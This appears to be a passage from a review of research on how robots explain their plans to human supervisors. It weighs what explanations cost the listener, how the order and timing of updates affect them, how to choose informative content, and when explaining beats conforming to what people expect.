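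The formula also extends to legible and predictable behaviour. A robot can make its goal clear by moving in a way that suits only that goal, or it can name the goal. To be more predictable, it can commit to part of its plan, for example by announcing that it will search the east wing before the west wing. Either announcement can save the robot from taking a longer route to make its intentions obvious.

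### Substitutes and complements

When a robot's plan would surprise someone, the robot can sometimes either explain the plan or do what the person expects instead. For example, if a commander doesn't know about an opening in a wall, the robot can mention the opening or take a detour that avoids it. Conforming is better when the detour is short, the commander is busy or the radio link is poor. Explaining is better when the detour is long, the robot will need the same route again, or the person doesn't know about a safety rule.

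Explaining and behaving as expected complement each other when explaining one thing lets the robot conform in everything else. As long as the commander believes that the passage from p1 to p8 is open, no route the robot can take will look like the best one. Once the robot says that the passage is blocked, the commander expects it to clear the rubble in the other corridor, which it can do.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe a similar case in which a software update lets a robot perform complex new manoeuvres. Using them all at once might alarm the person it works with, and explaining them all would take a long time. The robot could instead explain a few of the manoeuvres and otherwise behave as it did before the update, introducing more as the person gets used to them. MEGA doesn't plan such a sequence, because it chooses a plan and an explanation for one task at a time. To decide which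 manoeuvre to introduce first, a planner would have to account for how each explanation changes what the person expects in later tasks.

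## What an explanation costs the person

To decide whether an explanation is worth giving, MEGA estimates the effort it requires by counting the model updates. But the person also has work to do before the first update and after the last one. Suppose the commander is marking search areas on a plan of the building when the rescue robot turns away from the expected corridor. The commander has to notice the turn, work out what to ask, take in the answer, revise their picture of the building, and then find their place in the earlier work again.

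### The parts of the cost

Researchers measure what people notice by asking them to flag odd actions or rate their surprise, and the results vary a lot from person to person. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) describes a program that learns from people's ratings which steps they will find inexplicable. Of the 45 people who rated a robot's behaviour online, seven found nothing odd even in a run without explanations. The other 38 rarely saw the robot slip before being told that it might, but when they did, they mostly found the slip explicable. Explaining it would have taken up their attention for little benefit.

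Researchers usually measure the effort of framing a question by the number of questions asked and the time spent, but both are hard to interpret. Krarup and colleagues' warehouse volunteers spent about five minutes per question, but that includes the time they spent comparing the new plan with the old one. A low number of questions can mean that people were satisfied or that they couldn't think what to ask. In Fouilhé and colleagues' 131-person study, one group asked twice as many questions as the other in the same time and scored no higher.

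The time needed to take in an answer is easier to estimate. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, count the words and assume 160 words a minute for listening and 400 for reading. They chose the fastest comfortable rates, so the estimates are minimums. The estimates also cover only the time spent listening or reading.

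Researchers measure the effort of revising a mental model by combining a task that depends on the new information with a workload questionnaire, most commonly NASA's Task Load Index. People use it to rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. They usually fill it in once, at the end, so researchers can't separate the effort of changing a belief from the effort of the task itself.

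Researchers can measure how much an interruption disrupts people by giving them a second task. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) gave people three spatial puzzles to solve while they supervised a simulated Mars rover. However, the puzzles were meant to keep people busy, and the researchers did not report puzzle scores or how long people took to return to the puzzles after an explanation.

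### What a count of updates misses

Model reconciliation and MEGA both measure an explanation's burden on the person by counting updates, which a planner can do before anyone hears the explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues left this burden out of their simulated dialogues by assuming that communication takes no time.

The number of facts in an explanation is a fair guide to how long it takes to say. In Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' contrastive texts, each fact takes between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds to hear, whether the text contains four facts or ninety. The number of facts is a much poorer guide to how hard the explanation is to understand. According to Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (2019) that people attach different value to updates that are equivalent in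 theory.

In simple cases, people can also guess information that an explanation leaves out. This is why the program in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, after training on the 38 people's ratings, predicted that a smaller set of updates than the minimally complete explanation would be enough. A planner that always gave the full set would then take up the person's time with things they could have worked out.

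When an explanation leaves out too much, the person has to spend effort asking questions. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues that varied whether explanations were correct and whether they gave all the causes. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and these explanations took more effort and led to more requests for clarification. A planner that counts only the updates in its first answer leaves out the effort of the questions that follow.

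### The order of the updates

The order of updates also affects how easy they are to follow. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, proposed limiting the mental effort needed at each step of an explanation. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, then tried to learn the best order from people. In their opening example, Amy suggests a trip to an outlet. Monica encourages the plan by replying that her car is ready and the rain will stop soon, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday.

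Let M₀ be the mental model at the start and Mᵢ the model after i updates. The effort of an explanation with n updates is

ρ(M₀, M₁) + ρ(M₁, M₂) + … + ρ(Mₙ₋₁, Mₙ),

where ρ is a weighted sum of features of each change. The most important features measure how much the person's best plan changes, on the assumption that people replan after every piece of information. One such feature is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, divided by the cost of the more expensive plan.

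In the Fetch example, suppose the robot explains its four-step plan with two updates, "moving needs a lowered torso" and "tucking lowers the torso". After both updates, a plan with a crouch looks as good to the person as the robot's plan with a tuck. Assume the person chooses the robot's plan because they are watching it.

| First update | Expected after the first update | Expected after both | Total change |
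|---|---|---|---|
| Moving needs a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 1/4 + 2/4 = 0.75 |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 0 + 1/4 = 0.25 |

In the first order, the person switches to a plan with a crouch and then has to drop it, while in the second they change their expectation once.

The researchers learned the weights by having people play a helper outside a damaged nuclear plant. Someone inside had to reach the exit, and the helper could report dangerous locations only one at a time. Responses from 21 people gave weights of 0.44 and 0.46 to two measures of how much the plan's actions change, but only 0.04 to the change in the plan's cost. In an earlier test, set in an office after an earthquake, the learned order matched 23 of 27 new responses.

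Zakershahrak and colleagues conclude that people replan while they listen. But the weights come from people giving explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about listeners. In a further test, new participants inside the plant learned of the dangers in one of three orders.

| Order | People | Found the correct plan | Weighted workload | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from explainers | 27 | 96.3% | 41.9 | 25.9 |
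| Random | 48 | 85.4% | 52.5 | 34.0 |
| By distance from the start | 12 | 66.7% | 58.4 | 43.9 |

Listing the dangers by distance from the start did worst, although it sounds natural. But only 12 people in that group gave responses that passed the checks, and the researchers discarded 76 of the 163 responses overall. The gap in correct plans between the learned and random orders could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.25). The evidence on workload is stronger, because Zakershahrak and colleagues report a significantly lower weighted score for the learned order than for the other two.

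### Explaining while the robot works

A robot can also explain its plan in parts while carrying it out. In the rover study, the program compares the robot's plan with the one the person expects and finds the first action that differs. Just before that action, the robot gives the updates that lead the person to expect the action. The program then works out what the person expects next and looks for another difference. Fetch, for example, would pick up the block without comment and mention the arm just before tucking it.

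A later update may make an earlier action look wrong again. The strictest version of the method prevents this by requiring the whole plan so far to keep making sense. In practice, the researchers used a quicker search that backtracks when this happens, so the program has to prepare all the updates before the robot starts. A looser version checks only the next action, on the assumption that busy people don't think back to earlier ones. The last version requires only that the robot's actions so far could begin at least one plan that is optimal in the mental model.

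People recruited online supervised the rover for one session. The introduction left out some facts, including the rover's limited memory and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable, including two random actions that the researchers had added.

| Explanation | Updates | People | Actions questioned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
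| All at the start | 5 | 19 | 7.3 | 80.4% |
| The same updates, at random points | 5 | 19 | 8.8 | 74.6% |
| Before an odd action: whole plan so far makes sense | 6 | 20 | 5.3 | 85.8% |
| Before an odd action: next action makes sense | 5 | 18 | 5.3 | 85.2% |
| Before an odd action: fits any optimal plan | 3 | 18 | 4.9 | 87.2% |

The first two groups received the same five updates, but the group that got them at random points did significantly worse than the group that got them all at the start. Dividing up an explanation therefore helps only if each part comes when the person needs it. The well-timed versions did better than both of the others on the two measures in the table and on overall workload. One of them had six updates and another had three, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. A planner that minimised the number of updates would have chosen the explanation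 at the start over the version with six.

Zakershahrak and colleagues take the lower number of questioned actions as a sign of trust. They kept only participants who had spotted both random actions, so every further question was a false alarm. Participants raised about three false alarms each when explanations were well timed and five when all the explanations came at the start. The filter also removed anyone who had trusted the rover too much to notice a random action, but it removed 10 to 12 of the 30 people in every group, so the timing doesn't seem to have made people noticeably more or less careless.

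The well-timed explanations were spread out, so they interrupted people three or four times rather than once, and the researchers expected them to add time pressure. For someone whose other work takes a long time to resume, one long interruption may be better than four short ones. A commander who has to approve a plan in advance also needs the full explanation before the robot moves.

### Explaining only surprising actions

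In a familiar setting, most of what a robot does needs no explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people when they want an explanation and what it should contain. Their 33 volunteers, from several academic institutions, saw a picture of a kitchen robot and read about situations in which it did something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, but it heads for the dishwasher instead of the table where the cups are. For at least three of six such scenarios, each person rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations were.

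Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the ratings entered the regression as 1 to 5, its coefficients imply that 42% of people who were not at all surprised would still want an explanation, rising to 89% at the middle of the scale. Participants lost nothing by saying yes, which probably raised these figures. But players in the rescue game lost points for each request and still asked for explanations they didn't seem to need.

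| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that led to the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only a specific action | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues turned these results into two algorithms. The first decides when to explain:

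1. For each action a, the program keeps a set N(a) of the actions that the person expects to come next.
2. When the robot adopts a new routine, the program checks every pair of neighbouring actions in it. If the second action is not in N(a), the robot will explain it.
3. The program then adds that action to N(a), so the robot won't explain the same pair again.

The second algorithm selects what the robot says. It collects the conditions behind the current routine and the larger routines it belongs to, then goes through the coming actions until it reaches one that changes any of those conditions. The explanation consists of the conditions and the actions up to and including that one. In the kitchen, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and the actions are going to it and opening it. The robot can state the condition and both actions in one sentence.

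The first algorithm makes the robot talk less as it works with the same person, and designers can set N separately for each user. With ten actions there are only a hundred possible pairs, so the explanations must eventually stop. But pairs of actions measure surprise only crudely. A rescue robot that drives from one passage to the next produces the same pair, "drive, drive", on the expected route and on an unexpected detour. The algorithm would also keep the robot silent when it does something familiar for a new reason. Wang and colleagues implemented both algorithms in a simulated household but didn't test them with people.

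Usefulness ratings may not be the best guide to content either. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports that people made fewer mistakes when a system fitted its explanations to both their preferences and their performance than when it used preferences alone.

### Choosing what to say first

People listening to a plan may stop paying attention before the end, so the first few statements should tell them as much as possible. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose actions to mention by how much they narrow down what the robot is doing. Let P be the probability that the person gives to the robot's actual plan and beliefs. The *information gain* of a statement o is

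log P(after hearing o) − log P(before).

Suppose the person considers four plans equally likely. An action that occurs in all four gives them no information, but one that occurs only in the robot's actual plan raises that plan's probability from 1/4 to 1, a gain of two bits. The program tries every combination of a given number of actions and picks the one with the highest gain. This is easy for two actions from a plan of nine, where there are 36 combinations, but for five actions from a plan of fifty there are over two million.

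Ten people tested the method in a simulated warehouse. Each saw 12 scenarios in which a robot would collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. The robot's actions appeared one at a time, and after each one the person picked the robot's goal from three options or said they didn't know. When the most informative actions came first, people were right 85% of the time after seeing 20% of the plan, or about two actions. When the robot listed its actions in reverse, people needed half the plan to do as well, and in the normal order they needed almost all of it.

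Persiani and Hellström's method tends to reveal the goal first, whereas Wang and colleagues' volunteers rated an explanation of the goal alone as almost useless. The results don't conflict, because how informative an explanation is depends on what the person already knows. Wang's volunteers, in the kitchen, knew the goal, but the people in the warehouse didn't. Persiani and Hellström also assume that the person knows what the robot can do and is unsure only about its goal and the situation. If someone had a false belief about what the robot's arm can do, telling them which objects it will collect would not correct that belief.

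When a robot compares two plans, it can save time by leaving out what they have in common. In an example from Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, someone asks for a drink, and the robot can bring tea (plan cost 27) or cola (plan cost 59). Their program collects facts about both plans, removes those that don't distinguish the plans, and turns the rest into sentences. They used 30 pairs of plans from three planning domains to compare its texts with those of an earlier program that described each plan separately.

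| Level of detail | Facts in the comparison | Listening time, comparison | Listening time, separate descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 9 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 44.3 | 101 seconds | 171 seconds |
| 3 | 91.3 | 259 seconds | 783 seconds |

The researchers acknowledge that over four minutes is still far too long for a conversation, and their readability scores suggest that the texts suit college students. They propose starting with the shortest version and giving details on request. A robot could also compare only a few qualities, such as cost, which cuts the number of facts in the drinks example from 15 to 7. In the 2026 work described earlier, a language model shortened the most detailed texts much further, from about 11 minutes of listening to 50 seconds at the same speaking rate, but nobody checked whether the short versions kept the right facts. The 2025 evaluation involved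 no users, so it shows only that the texts are shorter.

### One explanation or a detour every time

A robot that behaves as expected spares the person an explanation, but it has to use the worse plan every time. Suppose a hospital robot delivers linen (the numbers here are invented). Staff expect it to use the main corridor, but the service lift would save d = 40 seconds per trip. Explaining this takes a member of staff E = 180 seconds: 30 to notice the robot and ask, 30 to listen, and 120 to get back to work.

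Let w be the value of one second of the robot's time compared with one second of the person's. Let q be the chance that the robot has to explain again on any later trip, because the person has forgotten or because someone new is on duty. Over n trips, the total costs in seconds of staff time are:

- conforming: n · w · d
- explaining: E · (1 + q · (n − 1))

| Value of the robot's time (w) | Chance of having to explain again (q) | Explaining is cheaper from |
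|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The 5th trip |
| 1 | 0.1 | The 8th trip |
| 0.1 | 0 | The 46th trip |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Never |

In the long run, explaining is worthwhile only if w · d is greater than q · E. On a ward with a new nurse every day, the robot may therefore do better to keep to the main corridor, but it should tell a small, permanent team about the lift. If someone is waiting for the linen, the robot's delay also takes up that person's time, and w is close to 1 or higher. The saving also depends on how long the person interrupted by the explanation takes to resume work. If that took 20 seconds instead of 120, E would fall to 80, and with w = 1 and q = 0, explaining would be worthwhile from the third trip.

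The example doesn't count later uses of the explanation. A rule about tucking the arm stays useful, but "the corridor is blocked" is useful only until somebody clears it. The calculation also leaves out trust, which could reduce the effort people spend on later explanations if they stop asking about every odd action, or increase it if they notice the robot making a mistake.

The experiments on order and timing don't give a realistic value for q because each participant took part in only one session. The 12 rounds of the rescue game are more like repeated encounters, but the game had no comparison group, so its results can't show how explanations affect trust. To estimate q, researchers would have to return to the same people after days or weeks and see which explanations they still remembered.

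### Effort that produces understanding

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the time a person spends on explanations, which this section has so far counted only as a loss, can also benefit them. By trying different inputs and asking why the system did or didn't produce a certain output, users gain insight into its behaviour, and their understanding comes closer to how it actually works. On this view, the effort of framing a question is partly useful, because people have to work out what they expected before they can ask about it. They would lose that practice if a robot anticipated every question.

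Two earlier results fit this idea, but neither shows that asking itself helped. People who could ask the household robot Roomie follow-up questions learned more about its faults, but they also received more information. People who asked the language models more about a parent's day tended to plan it better, but they may have been more motivated.

Low workload is therefore not always the right target. *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020) makes the related point that, depending on how much attention the task demands, the aim may be to keep a person's mental load steady rather than reduce it. Someone learning to supervise a robot on a quiet afternoon can handle mental effort that would overwhelm them during a rescue.

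Researchers could test whether asking helps people learn by pairing participants. One person in each pair would question the robot, and the other would receive the same answers in the same order without asking. Both would then predict what the robot does in new situations, immediately and again a week later. If the people who asked predicted better, the difference would show how much asking added to their understanding, and a planner could subtract the value of that added understanding from the cost of the dialogue.
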